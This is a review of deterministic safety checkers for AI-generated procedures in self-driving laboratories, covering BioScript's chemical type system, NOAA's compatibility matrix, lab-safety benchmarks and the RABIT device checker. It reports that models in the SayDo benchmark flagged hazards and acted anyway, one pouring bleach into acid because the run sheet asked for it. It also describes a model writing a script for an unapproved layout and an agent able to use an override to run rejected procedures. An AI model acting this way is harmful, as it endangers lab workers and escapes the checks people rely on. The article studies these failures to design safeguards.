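# Rule-Based Safety Checks on AI-Generated Laboratory Procedures

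## How an AI-written procedure reaches laboratory equipment

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, automated equipment performs them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. One example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots bake powders in ovens and scan the products with x-rays through the night. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the run halts and a sleeping graduate student gets an alert (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). Other laboratories start from a request in plain language. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built one, AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn such requests into molecular biology experiments. People still prepared the reagents and stepped in after some equipment failures (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*).

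A chemist who carries out their own procedure has many chances to notice that the flask is too small or that two chemicals should not be mixed. Automation removes most of those chances. One model may write the plan, a second program may translate it, and a robot arm may carry it out overnight, so a mistake in the plan can reach the equipment. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article, describes possible accidents, from near misses to catastrophic failures, and argues that safety needs more attention as these laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry.

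One safeguard is a deterministic checker, a program that applies explicit rules and always gives the same verdict for the same plan and the same recorded state of the laboratory. The full set of rules is called the rule base. A rule can be as simple as "no well receives more liquid than it holds". What the checker can catch depends a good deal on where in the process it runs, and the options are easiest to see by following one request through.

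### One request, from sentence to pipette

*Constraint-aware labware layout generation from natural language for heterogeneous laboratory robots* (Tahara-Arai, Inagaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of software that prepares work for the Opentrons OT-2, a benchtop pipetting robot with eleven numbered places on its deck. The test used food colouring in water, which is harmless. The request was to blend colour A with colour B in steps of 30 µL (microlitres), going from 300 µL of A and no B to 300 µL of B and no A, and to put 300 µL of each blend into wells 1 to 10 of the first column of a 96-well plate.

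Taken literally, this cannot work. Steps of 30 µL from one end to the other make eleven blends rather than ten, and a column of a standard 96-well plate has only eight wells. A person pipetting by hand would resolve both problems without much thought, but software has to resolve them too, and its choices end up in a script that perhaps nobody reads.

A language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did the first translation. It received the request and a list of available labware (plates, tubes, racks of pipette tips) and listed the items the experiment needed, each with a name, its contents, a quantity and a standard identifier. This list is the beginning of a structured protocol, a procedure written as typed steps with named substances, amounts, devices and settings so that a program can read it. If the list was malformed, the software prompted the model again, up to ten times. It accepted any well-formed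 list, whether or not it was correct. In ten trials, nine lists were correct.

An ordinary search program then tried places on the deck for each item and discarded every layout that broke a rule, such as the rule that the two colours could not be in neighbouring places, even diagonally. This stage, before the run, is the earliest point at which a check can be made. The plan is complete but nothing has moved, so a rejection only loses time.

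A language model then turned the chosen layout and the original request into a Python script of device commands, such as picking up a tip, drawing liquid from one well and releasing it into another. Before any run on a robot, a simulator supplied by Opentrons also checks the script for syntax errors and invalid commands. All the coloured-water scripts passed. The team ran one of them on a real OT-2, and a plate reader confirmed the colour gradient.

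A check can also sit between the script and the motors and examine each command before it runs. It considers the command together with the laboratory state, which is what the checker records about the laboratory at that moment, such as whether the pipette carries a tip or how full a well is. It can stop a command that was fine when the plan passed an earlier check but is no longer fine because somebody has since moved a plate. The last opportunity comes during the action, when a sensor detects a fault and the equipment halts, as the A-Lab does after a spill, though this is too late to prevent the spill itself. A runtime monitor is a check that works during execution and can pass, change or block the next action.

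Checks made before the run can miss errors, as a harder experiment by the same team shows. Tahara-Arai and colleagues asked their system to prepare reagents for qPCR, a method that measures DNA by copying it. Only one of ten attempts succeeded. Five failed while the model was still listing the labware, and in four more the simulator rejected the script because the model had used labware names that Opentrons does not define. The team also saw the model write a script for a different layout from the one the search program had checked against the rules and approved. They concluded that a dedicated compiler-like program should eventually replace the model in converting approved layouts into robot commands.

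### A rule base or a second model

*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes another pipeline, which already does that step by rule. One language model puts the protocol into structured form, a rule-based engine maps the result to device commands, and a second language model looks for errors. The second model can send the work back up to three times, and only commands that pass go on to the robot. Using rules to produce the commands and a model to check them is roughly the reverse of the arrangement in the coloured-water experiment.

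A language model reviewing a plan can read free text and may notice a hazard for which nobody wrote a rule. But it may approve a plan once and reject the same plan later, and no one can list in advance what it will catch. With a deterministic checker, a person can look up the rule that stopped a plan, correct that rule, and rerun old plans to see what changed. However, the checker misses any hazard its rules do not cover, and if a rule is wrong, it repeats the error every time the rule applies.

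Either reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a dangerous plan that passes the check, and a false alarm is a safe plan that the check stops. Suppose 100 plans arrive, 10 of them dangerous, and the checker stops 12 plans, of which 8 are dangerous. That makes 2 misses and 4 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 8/12, or 67%. Recall, the share of dangerous plans caught, is 8/10, or 80%. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

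F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 8) / (2 × 8 + 4 + 2) ≈ 0.73

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. The checker gets 94 of 100 plans right, but a program that approved every plan would get 90 right and catch nothing. F1 is also flawed because it gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, as the second form of the formula shows, even though a false alarm in a laboratory wastes an afternoon and a miss may start a fire.

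Precision also depends on how common dangerous plans are in the test. If a checker with the same recall stops the same share of safe plans, but only 10 of 1,000 plans are dangerous, it catches 8 of them and raises about 44 false alarms, so precision drops to roughly 15%. Test sets with a large share of dangerous plans can therefore make a checker's alarms look much more reliable than they would be in daily use.

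### Putting a protocol into checkable form

A program can apply a rule about volumes only if it can find the volumes in the procedure. *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs* (Shi, Meng and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, divides the work needed to make this possible into three levels.

The syntax level covers the form of each instruction. "Dissolve 10 g of sodium chloride in 100 mL of distilled water at 80 °C" combines an action, two substances, two amounts and a temperature, and the translator has to put each in its own slot. It does this with a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which arrangements of slots are allowed. This level also handles loops and branches, such as an instruction to repeat a titration until it reaches its endpoint.

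At the semantics level, the translator fills in missing details. "Room temperature" becomes a range of 20 to 25 °C. An instruction to centrifuge a sample may omit the speed and duration, which a machine needs. Shi and colleagues also track each substance through the procedure with a technique borrowed from compilers, the programs that translate computer code. The translator keeps a list of available substances, removing what each operation uses up and adding what it produces. The list should be empty at the end.

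The execution level concerns what happens when the steps run in order. If a procedure adds 35 mL of water to a flask and then 25 mL more, the flask has to hold at least 60 mL. Neither step contains that number, so the translator can find it only by going through the steps and keeping a running total.

That example also shows that a valid protocol can be unsafe. Both steps are well formed, with an action, a substance, an amount and a vessel that exists. If the vessel is a 50 mL flask, each amount would fit on its own, but together they overflow it. With water, the result is only a puddle. Shi and colleagues give a chemical example, an instruction to heat a mixture to 70 °C, which is fine if the catalyst tolerates heat but risky if some component decomposes.

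Researchers disagree about how to cover the execution level. Shi and colleagues argue against relying on the obvious method, which is to have experts write down every bad case as a rule. Errors during a run are of very many kinds, each of them rare, so a list of past accidents is little help in predicting the next one. This objection applies to every rule base. Shi and colleagues prefer to simulate the procedure, drawing on earlier steps and on similar operations in other protocols. But simulation does not fully avoid the problem, because it relies on a language model to extract the substances that each step uses and produces, and a wrong extraction will make the simulation wrong too.

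Their test does not settle the matter either. Across 75 experiments with 1,166 steps, the translator scored above 85% on average against translations by human experts. But the scores came from ROUGE and BLEU, which count overlapping stretches of text, so a translation that turned 25 mL into 250 mL would score almost as high as a correct one.

When a translator fills a gap in a protocol with a value such as "22 °C", a checker cannot tell that value from one the protocol's author chose. *LabCompiler* (2026) is more cautious. Its intermediate form keeps a qualitative description qualitative unless the protocol or an earlier screening stage has explicitly established a number. The drawback is that more steps reach the checker without a number to compare. Each operation also carries the exact passage of the approved protocol that supports it, so a reader can trace a doubtful setting to its source.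 The software assigns particular devices only later.

*Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) describes CLAIRify, an early system built around a rule-based check of form. The language model GPT-3 wrote chemistry procedures in XDL, a structured language for describing experiments. A verifier first checked that a program could parse the text, then that every action existed in the language, and then that each action had its mandatory properties and that any optional ones were legal. Finally, it checked that the plan declared all the equipment and reagents it used and that the laboratory had them. If the verifier found errors, it returned a list of them and the model tried again, up to ten times.

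The loop produced a valid plan for 105 of 108 published organic syntheses, against 92 for SynthReader, an earlier rule-based translator. On 40 simple procedures with edible household chemicals, CLAIRify handled all 40 and SynthReader none. In a trial on ten experiments, the model produced no valid plans when it was shown its faulty plan and told only that it was wrong, but produced valid plans for all ten when it was shown the plan with the specific errors. This favours explicit rules, because a checker that can identify specific errors also helps the model correct them.

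Most of the errors the verifier caught were grammatical. Of 642 errors in the organic syntheses, 306 were missing properties, and only 15 concerned equipment or reagents that the plan had not declared. For the household procedures, Skreta and colleagues also gave the system a list of their robot's equipment. With this list to compare against, the verifier found more undeclared items, which became the most common error at 47 of 116.

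The chemists who read the finished plans found faults that had passed every check. Some plans gave "boiling point" as a temperature. Others used the same vessel in two different steps without washing it. In Skreta and colleagues' demonstration, red cabbage juice turns pink with vinegar and blue with baking soda. If a robot ran the vinegar plan and then the baking soda plan in the same unwashed beaker, both plans would pass because the beaker is on the equipment list and every action is allowed. But the baking soda would react with leftover vinegar, the mixture would fizz, and the colour would not be a reliable result. The team proposed adding a rule against reusing dirty vessels, which would prevent this, but applying it requires information about the laboratory's current state, including which vessels are dirty, as well as the plan's text.

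The loop also has the side effect of making the model search for plans that pass the verifier. The model rewrites its plan until the verifier reports no errors, so any faults that remain are ones the verifier cannot detect.

### How models do without a check

Safety checks are worth the effort because models do not reliably write safe plans. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much models understand about laboratory hazards. The later version, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, describes a benchmark of 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, which contain 3,128 open-ended tasks. None of the 19 models tested exceeded 70% on identifying hazards. Proprietary models did well on the structured questions but had no clear advantage in open-ended reasoning. The benchmark first appeared in October 2024, so the 70%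 figure does not establish a limit for current models.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, March 2026) tests somewhat newer models and puts them closer to the equipment. Its 164 tasks use laboratory scenes photographed through a robot's cameras and draw on US workplace safety rules and the international system of chemical hazard labels. Models answered multiple-choice questions. In a second part, they had to find the hazards in a scene, explain them and write a plan. The safety score averages ten measures from this second part, so it is not the percentage of safe plans. The last two columns cover only moderate-risk and high-risk scenes, in which the right response is to stop and alert someone or to refuse.

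| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score | Risky scenes judged correctly (%) | Risk underestimated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained humans | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 | 22.9 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.2 had the best safety score of any model in the published results, but it underestimated the risk in a third of the risky scenes, more often than the much older GPT-4o did. Much of this weakness seems to be visual. Sun and colleagues found that the models' attention went to opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware. A checker that takes a structured protocol as input does not need to recognize glassware in an image, so part of this weakness has little bearing on the case for rules unless a camera supplies the laboratory state.

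*LABSHIELD* also provides evidence on whether a second model can review the plan. Sun and colleagues had a judge based on GPT-4o score each plan for feasibility under safety constraints, and separately measured how well the plan matched what human experts had written. Human plans scored 88.4% for feasibility and 85.4% for matching the experts, while GPT-4o's own plans scored 78.4% and 32.9%. Some of GPT-4o's plans may have been sound alternatives that the experts had not thought of, but Sun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lenient judge. The similar scores for human plans make that explanation more likely.

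These benchmarks test knowledge and judgement. Tahara-Arai and colleagues tested a more basic ability, obeying a rule stated outright in the instructions. They returned to the coloured-water task and made the same request 50 times, for a deck layout in which the two colours were not neighbours. GPT-4o, prompted directly, broke the rule in 24 of the 50 runs. When GPT-4o only listed the labware and the search program chose the positions, 34 runs gave a layout, and all 34 layouts obeyed the rule. The other 16 runs stopped early because the model's list was unreadable. The success rate rose modestly, from 52% to 68%. The change in the kind of failure matters more, because a run that stops early puts nothing on the deck.

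The newer GPT-5.4's layouts followed the rule in all 50 runs, with or without the search program, so the check did not improve compliance on this task. It did make the output more consistent, with 2 different layouts over 50 runs instead of 11. However, 50 runs without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, and the task had only a single rule about neighbours on a small deck.

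The most recent evidence suggests that a separate check will still be needed even if newer models know the hazards and follow simple rules. *SayDo* (November 2026), a benchmark, put current models in control of simulated robots and examined the episodes that ended in an unsafe action. In 90% of the unsafe episodes with a single exchange, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. The figure was 55% in longer episodes, where the model acted step by step and saw the results. Claude Fable 5.2 had flagged the hazard in all but one of its unsafe episodes. These percentages cover only the episodes that went wrong and do not show how often that happened.

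One example involved mixing bleach and an acid, which releases toxic gas. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described the combination in its reasoning as "a genuine hazard worth flagging", poured anyway, and then told the operator, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out." Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reported a test with robot arms in which OpenAI and Anthropic models also went along with dangerous requests, without any trick to get round their safety training. Such requests test obedience more than skill at planning experiments. But knowing more chemistry won't help much if a model recognises a hazard and proceeds because the instructions say so. A check outside the model would have stopped the pour, provided it had the power to block the command and a rule covering the two chemicals.

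## Checking which chemicals may be combined

A rule against mixing bleach with acid is easy to write, but writing one for every dangerous pair of chemicals is much harder. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) have classified about 9,800 chemicals, according to *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018). Those chemicals form about 48 million pairs, far too many to examine one at a time. The agencies instead sort the chemicals into 68 reactive groups and assess each pair of groups. This requires only 2,346 assessments, including each group paired with itself.

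Ott and colleagues turned these verdicts into a check that every program must pass before it runs. Other systems look up hazards one substance at a time, or only when an AI agent requests it.

### Reactive groups and the incompatibility matrix

A reactive group is a class of chemicals that react in similar ways because they have similar structures. Ketones, such as acetone, are one group, and acid halides are another. A chemical can belong to several groups, since one molecule may have several reactive parts.

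NOAA's *Chemical Reactivity Worksheet*, a fact sheet from 2012, describes a program that predicts hazards from these groups. The user selects some substances, and the program finds the groups each one belongs to. It then looks up every pair in an incompatibility matrix, a table with an entry for each pair of groups, and produces a chart of hazards with short explanations such as "Heat generated by chemical reaction causes pressurization". According to NOAA's web page for the program, if a reaction is likely to produce gas, the program also lists the possible gases and cites the literature behind the prediction. The same prediction function is part of CAMEO Chemicals, a database that NOAA's *About CAMEO Chemicals* describes as a tool for emergency responders and planners.

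The matrix has three verdicts. "Compatible" means that the agencies expect no hazardous reaction, "Incompatible" means that they do expect one, and "Caution" covers pairs that may be hazardous under some conditions. Slides by NextMove Software (2015), a maker of chemistry software, reproduce one corner of the matrix, which includes these entries for acids:

| | Carboxylic acids | Weak acids | Strong non-oxidizing acids |
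|---|---|---|---|
| Weak acids | Compatible | | |
| Strong non-oxidizing acids | Incompatible | Caution | |
| Strong oxidizing acids | Incompatible | Incompatible | Incompatible |

NOAA's fact sheet illustrates the program with derailed tank cars. Responders at a derailment can read the chemical names on the cars but may not know how much has leaked or how hot it is, so a tool that needs only names suits them well. A structured protocol gives the amounts, the temperatures and the order of the steps, and a checker that works only from group labels ignores nearly all of this.

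Compatibility ratings based on chemical groups can also be wrong for a particular pair, whether they mark it as compatible or incompatible. The US Coast Guard has a similar chart for ships that carry bulk chemicals, and the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, says the Coast Guard may make exceptions case by case. It can allow a pair that the chart marks as incompatible if the two cargoes meet the test standard for a compatible pair, and it can treat a pair as incompatible even if the chart marks it as compatible.

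### How BioScript checks a mixture

BioScript is a programming language for a laboratory on a chip, a small device that moves droplets across a grid of electrodes and can merge, mix, split and heat them. Ott and colleagues, at the University of California, Riverside, wanted biologists to read it like a recipe. A typical instruction is "mix water with blood for 10s". Programs can also react to sensors. One example program copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling a droplet. It weighs the droplet in each cycle and adds liquid if too much has evaporated.

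The safety check is a type system. In ordinary programming, a type describes what kind of value a name can stand for, and a compiler uses types to reject errors such as adding a number to a date. In BioScript, the types of substances are the 68 reactive groups. If a substance belongs to several groups, its type includes all of them, and Ott and colleagues call this a union type. The substances in their test programs belonged to three groups on average.

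Suppose a program mixes x₁ with x₂ and calls the result x. The compiler first confirms that both inputs are substances and that the program has not already used either of them up. This is much the same bookkeeping as the list of available substances that Shi and colleagues keep in their protocol translator. The compiler then takes every group g in the type of x₁ and every group h in the type of x₂, and looks up each combination in a table. Two substances with three groups each need nine lookups. If even one of the nine is hazardous, the compiler rejects the program. Otherwise, the type of the mixture has to include everything that the lookups return:

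T(x) ⊇ R(g, h) for every g in T(x₁) and every h in T(x₂)

Here T(x) is the set of groups that x may belong to, and R(g, h) is the table entry for groups g and h. The entry is a set of groups if combining g and h is safe, and undefined if it is hazardous.

BioScript's table lists the chemical groups that result from mixing, as well as NOAA's three verdicts. For each pair of groups, Ott and colleagues used a program to combine every chemical in one group with every chemical in the other. If any combination was incompatible, the program marked the whole entry as hazardous. A "Caution" verdict did not make an entry hazardous, so a pair with that verdict does not stop a BioScript program. When a combination produced a new chemical, ChemAxon, a commercial software library, identified the product's groups, which were added to the entry. The entry also kept both original groups, because some of each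 input remains after a reaction. The calculation took 31 minutes.

Tracking products lets the compiler find hazards that it would miss if it checked only the starting chemicals. Suppose P belongs to group A and Q to group B, and they react safely to form something in group D. The mixture then has the type {A, B, D}. If the next instruction adds a substance from group E, the compiler looks up A with E, B with E, and D with E. If only D with E is hazardous, the compiler still rejects the program, even though neither P nor Q is incompatible with the new substance.

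The compiler does all this before any droplet moves. It checks both branches of every condition and the body of every loop, so in the DNA program it checks the refill step even if the droplet never shrinks enough to need refilling. Programmers do not have to write the types. The compiler turns the program into a list of constraints and passes them to a solver, which searches for a set of types that satisfies them all. If none exists, the compiler rejects the program.

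The checker does not reliably identify the instruction that caused a rejection, a problem that Ott and colleagues left for future work. This matters more now than in 2018 because a language model may be writing the program. In Skreta and colleagues' trial, the model could repair its plan only after it was given the specific errors.

Chemists sometimes need a hazardous reaction, so BioScript also lets the programmer override a rejection after seeing the errors. This is reasonable when the programmer is a chemist. But if an AI agent can use the same override, the check can't stop it from running a rejected procedure, which is one reason why there need to be separate rules for who may approve commands.

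### What the safety theorem proves

Ott and colleagues proved that a program that passes the check never performs an unsafe mixture. The proof starts from a mathematical description of how programs run, one step at a time. This description contains no step for carrying out an unsafe mixture, so a program that reaches one is stuck. The proof then combines two results:

- **Progress:** a program that passes the type check has either finished or can take another step.
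- **Preservation:** after that step, the rest of the program still passes the type check.

Applying them repeatedly shows that an accepted program never gets stuck, no matter how many times it loops or what its sensors measure. Testing could not establish this, because tests cover only the programs and sensor readings that someone has tried.

The theorem applies only to a model of chemistry. In the model, a function determines whether two materials are safe to mix, and the proof assumes that every pair the group table allows is also safe according to this function. If the agencies' data omit a hazard, the table and the function can both be wrong, and the real droplets can react even though the theorem holds. The function takes the two materials and the mixing time as inputs, but not the materials' amounts or temperatures. The full language has a heating instruction, but the simplified language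 used in the proof does not. No theorem about a program can establish that a reservoir's contents match its label.

Ott and colleagues also proved that the search for types is complete, meaning that if any set of types would allow a program to pass, the solver will find it. The check will still reject some safe experiments, because the table uses worst-case assumptions about each group.

### The evaluation

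Ott and colleagues wrote BioScript programs for five real accidents. The American Industrial Hygiene Association had documented three of them, one involved swimming-pool chemicals, and the last was an explosion after a student combined three substances. The compiler rejected all five programs and accepted every assay (a laboratory test or procedure) that the team knew to be safe. The text gives 14 safe assays, but the results table in the 2018 paper lists 13, and the one in a shorter version by Ott, Loveless and colleagues (2021) lists 12. Finding the types took 1.6 seconds on average.

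That is a perfect score on a very small test. Even if the five accidents were a random sample, catching all of them would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a recall of only 55%. At the same level, accepting all 12 to 14 safe assays is consistent with wrongly stopping about a fifth of such assays. The accidents also test the table more than the type system. Four of the five consisted of mixing two chemicals once, and anyone who had looked up that pair in CAMEO Chemicals would have had a good chance of seeing the warning. In such cases, BioScript's contribution is that it always does the lookup, which is valuable because people evidently do not.

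In Ott and colleagues' other example, the compiler rejected a synthesis in what looks like a false alarm, although they present it as a success. Reaxys, a database of chemical reactions, lists 275 ways to make the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). The team wrote two of them in BioScript, and the compiler accepted one and rejected the other. The rejected synthesis combines water with acetonitrile, a common solvent, and the team writes that this mixture creates hydrogen cyanide, a very poisonous gas. But analytical laboratories pump mixtures of water and acetonitrile through their instruments every day. Acetonitrile belongs to a family of chemicals that can release cyanide under some conditions, and a rule that covers the whole family cannot distinguish those conditions from ordinary use.

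The accepted synthesis includes a heating step, but the temperature did not affect the result. So "safe" means only that the compiler found no incompatible groups. Ott and colleagues suggest that the type system could divide the whole Reaxys database into safe and unsafe procedures. If the acetonitrile example is typical, this filter would reject many useful procedures, and chemists would still have to check the ones it accepted.

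### What a table of pairs leaves out

The 68 groups form 2,346 pairs but 50,116 combinations of three different groups, about 21 times as many. NOAA's worksheet checks every pair in a larger mixture, so five chemicals produce ten predictions. NOAA states that the program considers only reactions between two chemicals at a time and does not predict catalytic interactions, in which one substance speeds up a reaction without being used up. Two chemicals that are harmless together for weeks may react quickly once a catalyst is added, and checking the three pairs separately may not reveal this.

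BioScript checks a little more because it uses the groups of earlier products in later lookups. Each lookup still covers only two groups, so it can miss a hazard that requires three substances at once.

Other omissions have nothing to do with the number of substances:

| What can change the hazard | NOAA's tools | BioScript |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and concentration | The prediction does not use them | Programs state volumes, but the types ignore them |
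| Temperature | The prediction does not use it | The types ignore it |
| Order of addition | The prediction does not use it | Follows the sequence of mixtures, but treats "A into B" and "B into A" alike |
| Heat build-up | Warns in words, without a calculation | No |
| New products | Lists possible gases | Adds the products' groups to the mixture's type |
| Unlisted substances | The user can add them to the worksheet | Needs reactive groups for every substance |
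| Vessel materials | Only if the user enters the material as a substance | No |

Ignoring concentration is probably the biggest source of false alarms. For example, the matrix marks carboxylic acids as incompatible with strong non-oxidizing acids. Vinegar contains a carboxylic acid, and stomach acid is mostly hydrochloric acid, a strong non-oxidizing acid, yet these dilute acids mix harmlessly when someone eats salad dressing made with vinegar. If a checker stopped every such pair, users would soon learn to override it.

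Temperature more often leads to missed hazards. According to the CAMEO Chemicals help text, the reactivity of most substances depends on temperature and pressure, but the compatibility chart has no place to enter either. The order of mixing also matters, but BioScript looks up the same two groups whichever chemical is added first. Chemistry students learn to pour strong acid into water and never the reverse, because a little water added to a lot of acid can boil and spatter.

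Heat builds up more easily in larger vessels. A vessel ten times as wide as another of the same shape holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much surface to lose heat through. A reaction that slightly warms a droplet may therefore run out of control in a large flask. BioScript's chip works with microlitres, which lose heat quickly, so even a longer record on the chip would not apply to larger equipment.

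Some hazards involve no mixing. A few liquids can react with themselves when they get warm, and some solids catch fire in air. CAMEO Chemicals puts alerts about these hazards on each chemical's datasheet. A checker that uses only the matrix would miss the alerts, and BioScript's mixing rule never applies to a protocol that only heats one such liquid. Water is also easy to forget as a reactant. In version 2.0 of the worksheet, NOAA included a new button for adding water to any mixture, according to its web page about that version, *Chemical Reactivity Worksheet (CRW)*.

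Unlisted substances are a larger problem for a self-driving laboratory than for an emergency responder, because the laboratory's purpose is often to make new compounds. The same page describes how to add new or proprietary chemicals to the worksheet, but the predictions for a new chemical then depend on choosing the right groups for it. Software can help because the groups follow from a molecule's structure, and BioScript already used ChemAxon to classify reaction products. Some molecules will still remain unclassified, and a checker that runs unattended needs a policy for them. When it cannot determine whether a plan is safe, it can either stop the plan (fail closed) or approve it (fail open). Failing closed is safer, but it could block the experiments that the laboratory exists to do.

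Ott and colleagues considered adding concentration and volume to BioScript's types. They proposed dividing each property into ranges such as low, medium and high to keep the table finite. But with three ranges for each property, set separately for each of the two substances, the table would grow from 2,346 entries to 187,578. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has the data to fill them in. PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, does not include how hazards change with concentration or volume. A laboratory could also use such a table only if it had recorded the concentrations of its own solutions, which it may not have done.

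### Looking up one substance at a time

A hazard list identifies substances that are dangerous on their own, not pairs that are unsafe to combine. *SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that uses such a list. The agent has access to more than 500 scientific programs, for tasks such as predicting the product of a reaction or the shape of a protein. A language model plans which programs to use and in what order, using a hand-built database that describes each one.

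The safety module compares molecules with hazardous compounds from PubChem, and proteins with toxic proteins from UniProtKB, a public protein database. For a molecule, it first makes a fingerprint, which is a record of the structural features the molecule contains. Then it calculates three standard measures of overlap with every entry on the list and averages them. If one molecule has a features, the other has b, and they share c, the measures are:

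- Tanimoto: c / (a + b − c)
- Dice: 2c / (a + b)
- cosine: c / √(ab)

The module flags a molecule if its highest average similarity to a known hazard exceeds 0.95, which is close to requiring an exact match. For two molecules with 40 features each, sharing 39 gives an average of about 0.97 and raises a flag, while sharing 38 gives about 0.93 and does not. The strict threshold limits false alarms, but the module detects little beyond known hazards. For proteins, it aligns the two sequences and uses the percentage that match.

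Ding and colleagues demonstrate the module with two reactions. For the first, which makes aspirin, the agent predicted the product and gave a normal report. The second had a toxic product, and the module warned that it needed careful handling. Two other agent designs, which had no safety module, predicted the same reaction and gave no warning. This shows that the module works in one case, but Ding and colleagues did not measure how often it misses hazards or raises false alarms. Their benchmark of 531 questions, on which the agent reached 94% accuracy, scores the choice of programs and the answers.

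Because the module checks one molecule at a time, it has no rule about combinations. Two ordinary chemicals that react violently would pass if neither was on the list. The module could catch a toxic product, but only if the agent had run a program to predict the reaction and the product closely matched a listed compound. Even with that prediction, it would not flag an explosion that left only harmless gases. The list is better suited to detecting attempts to design a poison, which concerns harmful purposes more than laboratory accidents.

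The agent does not choose whether to run the module, which is an advantage. But to save time, the module checks only the output of programs that the hand-built database marks as high-risk. If the database fails to mark a high-risk program, that program's output would not be checked.

### A compatibility tool the agent may choose to use

Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, let the agent decide which chemicals may be combined. They connected Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant running Claude Opus 5.5, to their group's data on crystalline solids. The agent proposes new materials and writes instructions for making them, and 2 of its 43 tools deal with compatibility. One, a contact tool, reports which crucibles, atmospheres and fluxes (molten salts that help a solid form) a compound can withstand. The other ranks a list of named substances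 by how strongly they attack the compound.

Both tools rely on calculated energies. For each pair among 193,416 stable compounds, a program found the lowest-energy set of compounds that the same atoms could form. If that set has a lower energy than the original pair, the two compounds react; otherwise, they can coexist. The calculation covered 18.7 billion pairs and took 15,533 core-hours. Reactions of three or more compounds are not in the stored table, but the agent can request them individually.

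This approach fills some of the gaps left by reactive groups. It treats each compound separately, includes vessel materials and predicts products. But it outputs an energy, which does not establish whether a combination is safe. 17.4 billion pairs, or 93% of the total, react, so a gate that stopped every reacting pair would stop almost everything. For example, iron and oxygen count as a reacting pair, yet a steel spatula in air is not dangerous. The energies are also values for absolute zero, and they do not show how fast a reaction would go.

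The calculated energies are least useful for reactions that release gas, which can burst a sealed vessel. When Pires and colleagues compared their calculations with published recipes, 95% of the gas-releasing reactions appeared not to run, because the calculations assume absolute zero and so leave out the entropy that drives gas formation. Pires and colleagues do not present the energies as a safety check. They write that considerations such as handling and hazards "have to come from elsewhere", and they expect the language model to supply them from the literature.

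The agent wrote three synthesis plans with the tools, and each time it called the contact tool first. In one, it found that the proposed compound would react with bare silica and alumina, two common container materials, and chose other crucibles. It also found a strong reaction with water, warned that this would release the toxic gas phosphine, and recommended a glovebox. Without the reaction data and accompanying notes, the same model answered the same question with a different compound and a plan that included no calculated check of the container, flux or atmosphere. Each result came from a single run, so they do not show how reliably the agent would run these checks.

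If a lookup is optional, the agent may forget to run it, leave a substance off the list it submits, or get a clear warning and carry on, much as the models in *SayDo* did with hazards they had flagged themselves. A gate avoids these problems if it reads the substances directly from the plan and can block it. BioScript's compiler does both, and later checkers such as LabGuard also include a rule against incompatible chemicals.

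The freedom to disregard a tool is sometimes useful, though. While Pires and colleagues' agent was designing a compound that had to survive moist air, the tool reported that strontium sulfide does not react with water, which in fact breaks it down. The agent recognized the error, stopped trusting the tool's results for water, listed moisture as an untested risk and proposed soaking a sample to find out. A gate built on the same energies would have approved the contact with water. But an agent with this freedom can also ignore a correct warning. One way to keep the benefit without the risk is to let the agent add objections to a plan but not remove the gate's.

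## Checking device states, limits and robot movements

A procedure that combines only harmless substances can still damage the equipment. The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, which uses robot arms to automate organic chemistry, has a device that doses powder into vials behind a software-controlled glass door. Several times, a programmer left out the command that opens the door, and the door broke.

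*Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset* (Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues, 2022) describes 128,785 device commands that computer scientists at the university logged over three months, originally for research on detecting cyberattacks. They supervised 25 of the runs. In 12 of these, somebody steered an arm with a joystick, and nothing crashed. The other 13 were scripted experiments, and three of them ended in a crash. An arm and the dosing device's door collided in two of the crashes, and an arm hit the syringe pump in the third.

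The group then built a deterministic checker for the laboratory, which Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) describe in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*. RABIT checks each command just before it reaches a device. Its rules cover doors, which BioScript's do not, as well as containers, positions and limits. They don't cover which chemicals may be mixed, so RABIT would pass a mixture that BioScript's compiler rejects.

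### Why each device's own limits are not enough

Most laboratory devices have some protection in their firmware, the permanent software inside them. The Hein Lab's hotplate lets the user set a safe maximum temperature, and a robot arm may reject coordinates that would drive it into the floor. But each of these limits covers only one device. Whether an arm hits a dosing device's door depends on where the arm is going and whether the door is open. The arm's controller has only the arm's destination, and the dosing device's controller has only the door's state, so neither can prevent the crash by itself. Two arms can collide for the same reason.

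A programmer can write a check that uses facts from both devices, and the Hein Lab's scripts contain some checks, including one that limits a dose of powder to 10 mg. Wattoo and colleagues object that programmers add these checks ad hoc and scatter them through the code. Relying on them is also risky because a programmer who forgets to open a door may just as easily forget to check whether it is open.

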